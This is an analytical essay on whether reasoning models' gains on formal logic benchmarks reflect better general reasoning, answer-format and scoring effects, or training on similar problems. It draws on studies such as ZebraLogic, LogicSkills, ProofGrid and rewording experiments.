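# What Reasoning Models' Gains on Formal Logic Benchmarks Show

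## Formal logic tests and three explanations of a higher score

A formal logic benchmark is a set of problems that test whether a language model can work out what follows from given statements, whatever those statements are about. Researchers have built many such tests since about 2020, and general-purpose models still did poorly on the harder ones well into the GPT-4 era. Scores then rose steeply with reasoning models, which are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 1,000 logic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 81.0% of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models without that training, solved 36.2%.

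A jump of that size does not show what improved. The newer models may reason better in general. They may also be better at writing answers in the format a scoring program requires, or they may have been trained on many similar puzzles.

### Validity, proof and countermodels

Formal deduction means drawing conclusions that follow from premises by their logical form alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) illustrate this with two inferences in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Inferring "Tom is tall" from "Tom is tall and thin" is formal deduction because the inference remains valid whatever adjectives replace "tall" and "thin". Formal deduction excludes the inference from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight", which depends on what the words mean.

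Nonsense words remove the temptation to lean on meaning. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, write test items in a vocabulary borrowed from Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, and one of them contains this argument:

> All raths are uffish. Zindle is a rath. Therefore Zindle is uffish.

The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true. Exchanging the second premise and the conclusion produces an invalid argument: all raths are uffish, Zindle is uffish, therefore Zindle is a rath. We can show that it is invalid with a countermodel, an invented situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. This one needs only two objects, numbered 0 and 1. Both are uffish, only 0 is a rath, and "Zindle" names 1.

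One situation can refute an argument, but no single situation can establish that an argument holds in all of them. For that one needs a proof. Natural deduction is a way of writing proofs step by step with a few fixed rules, close to textbook reasoning. With $R$ for "is a rath", $U$ for "is uffish" and $z$ for Zindle, the valid argument takes four lines:

1. $\forall x\,(Rx \to Ux)$: for every $x$, if $x$ is a rath, then $x$ is uffish (premise).
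2. $Rz$: Zindle is a rath (premise).
3. $Rz \to Uz$: if Zindle is a rath, then Zindle is uffish (from line 1 by universal elimination, since what holds of everything holds of Zindle).
4. $Uz$: Zindle is uffish (from lines 2 and 3 by implication elimination, which takes "if A then B" together with A and yields B).

Most people would combine lines 3 and 4 into one step. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) also treats the whole inference as one step, using a rule called modus ponens, and mentions in a footnote that natural deduction splits it in two. Whoever scores proofs has to decide how large a step to allow, since this is a matter of convention.

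### The main kinds of test

The oldest of these benchmarks use templated English, sentences that a program makes by filling in fixed patterns. For RuleTaker, introduced in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) wrote a problem generator, a program that produces unlimited new problems of one kind with answers known to be correct. It makes up a few facts ("Bob is big") and rules ("Big people are rough"), derives everything that follows, and gives the model a statement to label true or false. A statement counts as false if the facts and rules don't prove it. In one example, Bob is big and round, and a rule makes young, round people kind, but nothing settles whether Bob is young. The correct label for "Bob is kind" is therefore false. In textbook logic these premises leave the question open, so a model that follows textbook logic can be marked wrong.

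*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added a version with a third label, "unknown", and had the model also output a proof naming the facts and rules it used. In Saparov and He's PrOntoQA, the model must answer true-or-false questions, often about invented categories, and give a chain of thought. The test's sentences are so simple that a program can translate each line of the model's reasoning back into logic and check it.

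Students and researchers wrote the premises for *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), which contains 487 short sets of them. The model must label each conclusion true, false or unknown. One set lists the six types of wild turkey, states that Tom is a wild turkey, and rules out five of the types for him. So "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true, "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown. FOLIO has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, while RuleTaker and ProofWriter use only 101 words and 48 sentence structures for half a million problems. Even FOLIO's prose is stilted, according to Arkoudas and Batzoglou, because its writers wanted sentences that translate easily into logical notation.

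Puzzles present the logic through a story. In knights and knaves, every character either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave). If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she must be lying, so she is a knave and Bob is a knight. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned these puzzles into a benchmark with its own generator in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. The model must state every character's role, and one mistake fails the puzzle.

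The ZebraLogic puzzles are logic grids about a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on, with clues such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3". The largest have six houses and six attributes, which allows $(6!)^6$, or about $10^{17}$, arrangements before the clues are applied. The model must output the complete grid in JSON, a rigid text format that programs can read. Lin and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right.

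Guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right on average, and a model can reach a correct label through bad reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built ProofGrid around machine-checked proofs. In its proof-writing tasks, the model writes a natural-deduction proof in a language small enough to fit into a prompt, and a program verifies the steps. In other tasks, the model checks a finished proof or fills in missing parts. LogicSkills has separate tasks for translating a sentence into a formula, producing a countermodel, and identifying by number which of six conclusions must follow. A theorem prover checks the formulas and countermodels by meaning, so an unusual but equivalent formula still counts as correct.

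### Reasoning models and their training

Most reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A program checks each answer, and the model receives a reward when the answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a working system was developed.

For every training question the model writes 16 separate answers. A program gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the training algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

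$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, and limits how much one update can change the model. No one grades the reasoning that leads to an answer, but DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, still began to write longer and longer chains of thought, in which it checked earlier steps and tried alternatives. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples in readable prose and further rounds of training.

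Two details of the recipe matter for logic scores. First, the reward is the sum of equally weighted parts for accuracy and format. To earn the format part, the model must enclose its reasoning in designated tags and, in mathematics, put the final answer in a specified place. When all 16 answers to a question are wrong, only the format part can differ between them, so under the formula above the model learns only formatting from that question. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists checks of output format among its typical examples of verifiable rewards. Second, the training subjects can include logic. DeepSeek used program-checked rewards in mathematics, coding and "logical reasoning", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes formal logic among the domains that suit the method, since a program can check proofs. A reasoning model may thus have practised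 long reasoning, answer formatting and logic problems in the same training run.

### What a logic score is supposed to measure

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. About a fifth of the benchmarks required structured answers such as JSON, which can be difficult to produce regardless of the question. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that formatting errors are not mistaken for reasoning errors.

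Two checks on construct validity compare a test's scores with scores on other tests. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with those on tests of the same or closely related abilities, and discriminant validity means that they diverge from those on tests of different abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives an example from the psychology of intelligence, where a reasoning score should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If scores on a deduction test tracked the recall of obscure facts as closely as they tracked scores on other deduction tests, the test would be a poor measure of deduction, even if its problems were hard.

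As convergent evidence for ZebraLogic, Lin and colleagues report that it ranks models similarly to MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They infer that logical ability goes together with other kinds of reasoning. The inference is reasonable, but mathematics and code are also the subjects in which verifiable rewards are easiest to apply. A company that trains hard on logic, mathematics and code would therefore top all three rankings even if its model had learned three separate skills. Freiesleben notes that the expected pattern of agreement between tests comes from studies of people, so when a model's scores don't fit it, either the test or the theory may be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because benchmark design is still new.

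### Three explanations

One explanation for the higher logic scores is that training with verifiable rewards improved the models' general reasoning. The reward for accuracy does not depend on which method the model uses, so training most often reinforces methods that work on many problems, such as trying a case, noticing a contradiction, going back, and checking the result. These methods are not specific to mathematics or code, and solving a logic grid or searching for a countermodel requires them too. The results of Rabern and colleagues fit this explanation well. OpenAI's o3 scored above 95% on all three LogicSkills tasks, while models without reasoning training did well at picking valid conclusions but mostly failed to build countermodels.

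A format effect is the part of a score difference that comes from how answers must be written, extracted or scored. Advocates of this explanation can point out that a model that solves a whole grid but misspells one entry gets the same zero as a model that solved nothing, and that reasoning models have been trained directly in answer layout. When *Tulu 3* switched from extracting MATH answers in one fixed format to checking three, some scores rose by up to 10 points, with no change to any model. Differences in test procedure can also affect scores. Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs for o1 but ran other models once. This favours o1, but it cannot explain much of the gap, since DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.7% without the extra attempts.

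A training-distribution effect is the part of a score difference that comes from training on problems like those in the test. It can occur even if no test item leaks into the training data. The eight-person version of knights and knaves alone has about $10^{24}$ possible puzzles, so a developer can train a model on millions of them without using any from the benchmark, and the model will still learn that kind of puzzle thoroughly. For RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on problems from their generator, and it labelled about 99% of new ones correctly. It scored 97.6% on five-step problems after training on problems of up to three steps, but 12.3%, far worse than guessing, when the training problems had at most one step. Clark and colleagues explicitly left open whether the model was reasoning at all. Given RoBERTa's results, a near-perfect score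 on a familiar kind of problem is weak evidence of general reasoning ability.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about what happens to the reasoning models' lead when an experimenter changes the test or the training.

| Change | If the gain is general reasoning | If it is a format effect | If it is a training-distribution effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring becomes lenient | Lead stays | Lead shrinks or vanishes | Lead stays |
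| Wording changes, logic stays the same | Lead stays | Lead stays if the answer format does | Lead shrinks as the wording moves away from the training problems |
| Problems get longer | Lead holds or grows, until the model runs out of room to reason | Lead changes with the length and complexity of the required answer | Lead holds near the trained lengths, then falls away |
| The logic task changes, for example from labels to countermodels | Lead carries over | Lead depends on how strict the new answer format is | Lead carries over only to tasks that resemble trained ones |
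| A model trains on logic alone | It also improves in mathematics and other reasoning | It improves wherever tests use a similar answer format | It improves on the trained tasks and little elsewhere |
| Other reasoning tests | Lead appears on unfamiliar kinds of problem too | Lead appears mainly where the answer format is strict | Lead appears in trained subjects such as mathematics and code |

The tests in the table differ in how well they distinguish the explanations. Lenient scoring isolates the format effect but cannot separate general reasoning from practice on similar problems. Longer problems distinguish the explanations poorly, because every explanation allows for some decline. Training on logic alone separates general reasoning from practice better than any other test in the table, since the experimenter knows what the model practised. But it shows what such training can do in one,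 usually small, model, not what happened in o1 or o3, whose training data OpenAI has not published in comparable detail.

A single gain can also have several sources, and their separate effects may not sum to the total. In an invented example, an older model solves half the problems and writes 80% of its solutions in readable form, so it scores 40%. A reasoning model solves 80% and writes all of them readably, so it scores 80%. Fixing only the older model's layout would raise its score to 50%, a gain of 10 points. Improving only its reasoning would raise it to 64%, a gain of 24 points. The remaining 6 points of the 40-point gain appear only when both improve, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

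Practice on similar problems can also build wider skill. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, neither of them a reasoning model, on knights-and-knaves puzzles. After training, the models solved many of the training puzzles but failed those same puzzles when one statement was changed slightly, which is a sign of memorization. Yet the training also generally improved their accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer characters than the ones they had practised.

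Format can lower a score as well as raise it. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language, to make it easier to read, and measured a slight loss in performance. Rabern and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 200,000 examples of translating sentences into formulas and building countermodels. Its accuracy at picking valid conclusions fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because it often followed the layout of its training tasks and never named an option. The share of responses with a definite choice fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%.

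## Answer format, scoring rules and test set-up

A model can lose a point because its answer is wrong or because the scoring program cannot find an answer to mark. If every response without a readable answer counts as wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of responses with a readable answer} \times \text{accuracy among those responses}.$$

This identity makes it possible to work out how much format contributed to the drop that Rabern and colleagues measured. After they trained Llama-3.2-3B on translation into formulas and on countermodels, its accuracy at picking valid conclusions changed as follows:

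$$\text{before: } 0.973 \times 0.377 \approx 0.367 \qquad \text{after: } 0.610 \times 0.350 \approx 0.213$$

If only the readable share had fallen, accuracy would have dropped by 13.7 points, to 23.0% (0.610 × 0.377). Lower accuracy among the readable answers accounts for the other 1.6 points. Because the factors multiply, taking the two changes in the opposite order attributes 12.7 points to the readable share and 2.6 to accuracy. Format therefore accounts for 13 or 14 of the 15 points lost. The rest may be chance, since it is estimated from about 292 readable responses before training and 183 after.

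Many of the trained model's unreadable responses copied out the six candidate conclusions with little comment. Others repeated one pattern in numbered steps without choosing an option. Rabern and colleagues put no validity questions or general instructions into the training data, so they expected the model to drift toward the layouts it was trained on. The training did improve the skills it targeted, raising accuracy from 8.3% to 95.7% on translation and from 0% to 22.7% on countermodels.

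The model gave no readable choice on 117 of the 300 questions, and the arithmetic cannot show what it would have answered. Its accuracy would have been 60.3% if it had got all of these right and 21.3% if it had got none right. Attributing the loss to format assumes that the model would have done about as well on these questions as on the others. That is doubtful for the responses that kept repeating themselves, since a model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to finish its response.

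The identity also gives the minimum share of unreadable answers needed for formatting alone to explain a gap on other benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, o1 scored 81.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.2%. If Claude had solved as many puzzles as o1 and scored lower only because of formatting, at least 44.8% of its answers must have been unreadable. A failure rate that high would be easy to see in the raw outputs.

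Rabern and colleagues found that 27.1% of the wrong countermodels from the ten models they tested had missing or malformed parts. The other 72.9% were well formed but did not refute the argument, usually because they made a premise false. GPT-4o scored 10.0% and o3 scored 98.7%. If GPT-4o's errors divided in the same way, giving it full credit for every malformed countermodel would raise its score to about 34%, so format could explain some of the gap but not most of it.

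### A proof checker that overlooks small slips

There are many more places to make a mistake in writing a formal proof than in choosing among six options. In one ProofGrid task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models 400 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The problems are fairly easy. Three quarters involve at most three basic statements, and at least one model found a correct proof of 36 lines or fewer for 90% of them. The models had to write their proofs in ProofGrid's own small language, NDL.

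On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct plan in English, but the strict checker rejected its formal proof because of an error in the first step. That step took apart a statement of the form $p_1 \land p_2 \land p_3$. NDL parses this as $p_1 \land (p_2 \land p_3)$, so the rule that extracts the left part yields $p_1$, but Gemini wrote that it yields $p_1 \land p_2$.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a lenient version of the checker. It first repairs the notation, for example by inserting missing braces or replacing square brackets with round ones. Then it checks the proof step by step. It treats $p$ and $\neg\neg p$ as the same statement, ignores the order of the parts in an "and" or "or", and accepts the rule for the left part where the proof needed the rule for the right. It stops at the first serious error, such as a conclusion that does not follow from what the proof has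 established, and records the type of error.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Strict | Lenient | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Optional mode, setting not named | 93% | 99% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 60% | 94% | 34 |
| o3 | Yes | 53% | 80% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Yes | 21% | 60% | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 21% | 33% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 23% | 35% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | No | 10% | 15% | 5 |

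The lenient checker raised scores by 19 points on average. It narrowed the gaps among the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 33 points under the strict checker and by only 5 under the lenient one. But the gap between reasoning models and the others mostly widened. For example, o3's lead over GPT-4o grew from 43 points to 65. The two DeepSeek models are an especially good comparison because they share a base model. They tied at 21% under the strict checker, and the reasoning model led by 27 points under the lenient one.

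The lead of o3 over GPT-4o grew in absolute terms when tidiness no longer affected the score. The format explanation predicts that it would shrink, because it attributes reasoning models' lead mainly to tidier answers. However, both models' scores rose by about half, so o3's lead stayed the same in relative terms.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain the pattern by dividing proof writing into finding a plan and carrying it out. Repairs help only with the second part. The lenient checker made about three repairs per proof to GPT-4o's 400 proofs, but most of those proofs still contained a deeper mistake. It made nearly six per proof for R1-0528, and these were often enough to make the proof correct. The best models gained little from repairs because they had few failed proofs to fix.

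Arkoudas and Batzoglou give arguments on both sides about how much leniency is fair. The models had hardly any chance to practise NDL before the test, and a good logician would also slip in an unfamiliar notation. On the other hand, the rules take up only a few pages, the prompt includes worked examples, and the braces and semicolons resemble those of programming languages that the models know well. Following explicit rules is arguably part of reasoning. Some of the errors that the lenient checker overlooks also seem closer to mistakes in logic than in notation. In a very simple problem, GPT-5.2 had "B if and only if A" and needed "if B then A", but it applied the rule that yields "if A then B", an error that would probably lose a point in a logic exam.

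The lenient checker can also be too strict. One DeepSeek proof split a problem into two cases and reached the desired conclusion in the first and a contradiction in the second. A contradiction implies anything, so the argument was nearly complete, but the checker rejected it. For both reasons, the 19 points are only a rough estimate of how much notation lowers the score.

### Formatting during and after reasoning

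*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested whether requiring a particular answer format makes the reasoning itself worse, which re-marking finished responses cannot reveal. Fan gave models the same problems with different instructions for the answer. One prompt asked for step-by-step work and a final number. Two others required JSON or XML with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. A fourth asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of a longer, more demanding prompt.

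The four main models had these accuracies on 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. Fan turned on extended thinking only in a separate exploratory run.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% | 43.0% |
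| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

The losses were much smaller on the one deduction task, 100 multiple-choice problems about the order of seven objects. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, JSON changed accuracy by +2 points for Sonnet, −3 for Haiku, −5 for GPT-4o and −8 for GPT-4o-mini. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could easily be noise.

Fan reports no failures to extract an answer from any completed response. In terms of the identity, the readable share stayed at 100%, and the whole loss appears as lower accuracy among readable answers. A high readable share therefore doesn't rule out a format effect. Part of the reason is that the extraction program takes the last number in the response if it finds no answer in the expected place, so a response that breaks off in the middle of a calculation counts as a readable wrong answer.

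With a limit of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit the limit, and almost all of those were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens lifted Haiku's accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, which recovered 87% of the loss. Most of the apparent reasoning failure in Haiku's row of the table was therefore due to the token limit. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely improved its accuracy.

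Fan attributes the remaining loss to competition for capacity. To write valid JSON, a model has to keep track of brackets, field order and quotation marks in the same text in which it solves the problem, and a model near its limit has no spare capacity for this. Two further experiments support this explanation. As the required structure became more elaborate, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 47.1% and then to 36.3%. When the models reasoned in free text and then converted the result to JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%.

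But capacity is hard to measure independently of the losses it is supposed to explain. Sonnet and Haiku solve equally many problems in free text, so their accuracy gives no reason to expect formatting to hurt only Haiku. Fan points to their efficiency: on problems that both solved, Sonnet's median response took 94 tokens and Haiku's 665. This fits the limit on length better than a general shortage of capacity. Another problem is that Sonnet's score of 93% with the full JSON structure did not replicate, as two later reruns gave 60% and 63%. Fan suspects a change in how Anthropic served the model, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. If the later figures are right, a strong model can lose 30 points to formatting, which casts doubt on the claim that strong models lose little accuracy to it.

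Findings differ on how common such losses are. Fan cites a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and argues that the two results are compatible because losses appear only on problems near the limit of what a model can solve.

The result about delayed formatting matters most for reasoning models, because their chain of thought lets them solve a problem before they have to format the answer. In Fan's exploratory run on 133 competition problems, extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy under JSON from 91.0% to 94.7% and narrowed the gap to free text from 5.3 points to 2.3. Those differences come from only a few problems and are not statistically significant. Still, reasoning models may have an advantage on any test that makes other models reason and format at the same time. Judging by the seven-object problems, that advantage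 would be a few points in deduction, far less than the gaps in LogicSkills or ZebraLogic.

Some answer formats leave a model no room to work through a problem. When Fan allowed only a JSON object containing the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard mathematics problems fell to 17.0%. Adding a field for reasoning brought it back to 58.7%. If an ordinary model must give only its answer while a reasoning model first reasons in hidden text, comparing their scores will mostly measure the effect of being able to write out the work.

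### When step-by-step work counts as format

The case for a large format effect depends partly on what "format" means. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the word for the step-by-step layout of a solution. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and concluded that most of the resulting gains in mathematics come from matching that layout.

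Yang and colleagues used only ten examples in their main experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and compared different versions of the examples. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Ten correct solutions | 64.0% |
| Ten solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
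| Ten solutions with steps out of order | 52.4% |
| Ten solutions with garbled text | 51.6% |
| Ten solutions to other problems | 46.7% |
| Ten bare answers | 8.3% |

Ten examples can teach a model little mathematics, so it must already have had most of the ability that the training brought out. Training on solutions with wrong answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the model was not learning new facts or methods from the examples. The evidence so far supports Yang and colleagues.

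Training on bare answers made the model far worse, even though they were in the layout that the scoring program expects, so the gain cannot come mainly from answers becoming easier for the program to read. The model improved because it learned to write out steps, each of which gives it an intermediate result to build on. The content of the steps also mattered, since training on solutions that belonged to other problems kept the step-by-step format but produced only about a third of the gain.

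The finding is also limited to small, capable models. On a slightly wider set of benchmarks, ten examples gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 86% of the improvement that its developer achieved with full instruction training. The figure was 25% for Qwen2.5-32B, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B gained nothing. Yang and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning behind most reasoning models, although some models have also improved with rewards unrelated to correctness.

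In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) compared three models from December 2023 with three from August 2024 on deduction problems from PrOntoQA. All six predate OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The problems took one to three steps to solve and contained irrelevant statements and premises that are false in the real world. Because a generator produced new problems, the models could not have memorized them.

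With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 83% in 2023 and usually replied with a single word. GPT-4o scored 93% in 2024, and its responses averaged 300 tokens. When McGinness and Baumgartner gave both models a worked example and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 94% and GPT-4o 93%. GPT-4o's lead with the plain prompt came mainly from writing out its reasoning without being told to.

McGinness and Baumgartner attribute almost all of the improvement since GPT-4 to hidden system prompts (instructions that a company adds to the user's) or to training that makes models answer step by step by default. They do not estimate the share of each. There is a small clue in the results for Llama 3.1 405B, which they state they called without a hidden prompt. It still wrote 88 tokens on average with a plain prompt, presumably because of its training.

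Their conclusion that reasoning had "stalled" goes further than the scores allow. GPT-4 already reached 99% with the best of their prompts, so a better reasoner had almost no room to show it. Their scoring rule also compresses differences, because it treats an unclear response as the answer "false". If $r$ is the readable share, $a$ the accuracy among readable answers and $f$ the share of unreadable responses for which "false" happens to be correct, then

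$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1 - r)\,f.$$

A model that gives readable answers to 80% of questions and gets 90% of those right scores 72% if unreadable responses count as wrong. If unreadable responses count as "false" instead, and "false" is correct half the time, the same model scores 82%, and a model that never gave a readable answer would score 50%.

Whether habitual step-by-step work is a format effect or better reasoning is partly a matter of definition. McGinness and Baumgartner cite o1's hidden chain of thought as further evidence that gains come from prompting techniques. This claim seems too broad. Prompting GPT-4 to write steps was enough for it to match its successor on three-step problems, but on harder tasks the steps also have to be right. R1-0528's lead over DeepSeek-V3 under ProofGrid's lenient checker shows that a model can get better at producing correct steps.

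### What a model may keep between moves

Test set-up can affect a model's score even when its answers are easy to mark. ARC-AGI-3, which is not a formal logic test, consists of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player must discover. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

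ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups that differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one, at a lower cost. This 37-point gain is much larger than the gain from replacing the model with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored less than 8 points higher in the standard set-up.

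OpenAI had already reported a large effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard set-up. Since there was so little new reasoning to preserve, much of the difference presumably came from access to the earlier conversation. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the first figure came from the adapted set-up and the second from the standard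 one. With the standard set-up for both, GPT-6 Astra's lead shrinks from 92 points to 55, which is still very large.

Neither set-up gives the model's "true" score. A person who could keep only short notes between moves would also play worse, even though their ability to reason had not changed. But deciding what to write down is also a skill, and the standard set-up tests it. A fair comparison requires testing all models under the same conditions, or testing each under several.

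Most formal logic tests consist of a single question and answer, so the model has no earlier moves to keep track of. The nearest equivalent in these tests is the token limit, which lowered Haiku's score by about 30 points in Fan's experiment and could easily lower a reasoning model's score more, since its answers are longer. Experiments that vary limits, layouts and checkers can show how much of a score depends on them, but not where the remaining ability came from. For example, R1-0528's 27-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 remains after every repair that the lenient checker makes, but it could still come from training on similar proofs.

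## The same problem in different words

Rewording a problem without changing its logic can help to separate general reasoning from practice on similar problems. A model that works from the premises should give the same answer as before, while one that has learned to handle a single style of problem should do worse when the style changes.

### Two descriptions of one line of people

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a program that generates problems about people standing in a line. Each problem describes the line one pair of neighbours at a time ("Amy is in front of Bob"), with the statements in shuffled order, and asks whether the person at one end stands in front of the person at the other. The lines have between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 problems for each length. A second version of each problem rewords some statements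 ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them all again, which doesn't change the correct answer.

Let $R$ be the share of problems that a model gets right in both wordings, $D$ the share that it gets wrong in both, and $U$ the share that it gets right in only one. Then

$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{mean accuracy} = R + \frac{U}{2}, \qquad \text{invariance} = R + D.$$

A problem that the model solves in one wording counts as half a success, so $U$ enters the accuracy at half weight. Invariance is the share of problems on which the two answers agree, whether or not they are right. $R$ measures robust correctness. For GPT-4.1 and lines of 1,024 people, $R$ was 56.8%, $U$ was 32.7% and $D$ was 10.5%, so

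$$\text{mean accuracy} = 56.8 + \frac{32.7}{2} \approx 73.1\%, \qquad \text{invariance} = 56.8 + 10.5 = 67.3\%.$$

On almost a third of the problems, whether GPT-4.1 was right depended on the wording. With four people in the line, its mean accuracy was 98.3% and its $R$ was 97.0%. As the lines grew, $R$ fell by 40 points and mean accuracy by only 25.

Simpler figures can hide this. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% in the original wording and 72.0% in the other, but its $U$ was 32.9%. The two scores were close because gains and losses on individual problems nearly cancelled out. High invariance can mislead too, since a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly invariant and right half the time. With eight people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 75.3% of the pairs, but its accuracy was below 60% in both wordings.

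Some answers would have changed even without rewording, because language models choose their words partly at random. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 an identical prompt twice, the two answers agreed 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% across different wordings. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.9 to 11.1 points in all six models of the main experiment. Most of the effect came from turning the statements round. When the generator turned every statement round without changing their order, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 84.1% and GPT-5's from 94.1% to 82.4%.

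The choice of relation also mattered. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy in the original wording fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half the questions. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

None of the six models reasoned at length in these runs, so the results describe snap answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini are not reasoning models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at minimal effort and produced no reasoning text, and Jiang and Zhai switched off thinking in the two Qwen models. The prompt also restricted answers to only "yes" or "no".

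Jiang and Zhai point out that the questions also allow a shortcut. A person at either end of the line appears in only one statement. If that statement is "Heather is in front of Charles", Heather must be at the front, and a model can answer without following the chain. So a question about a line of 1,024 people may test whether a model can find and read one sentence in a long text, rather than whether it can carry out 1,023 steps of deduction.

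### More reasoning and a longer line

Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The lines of 2,048 people formed a separate block.

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded | Invariance | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
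| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

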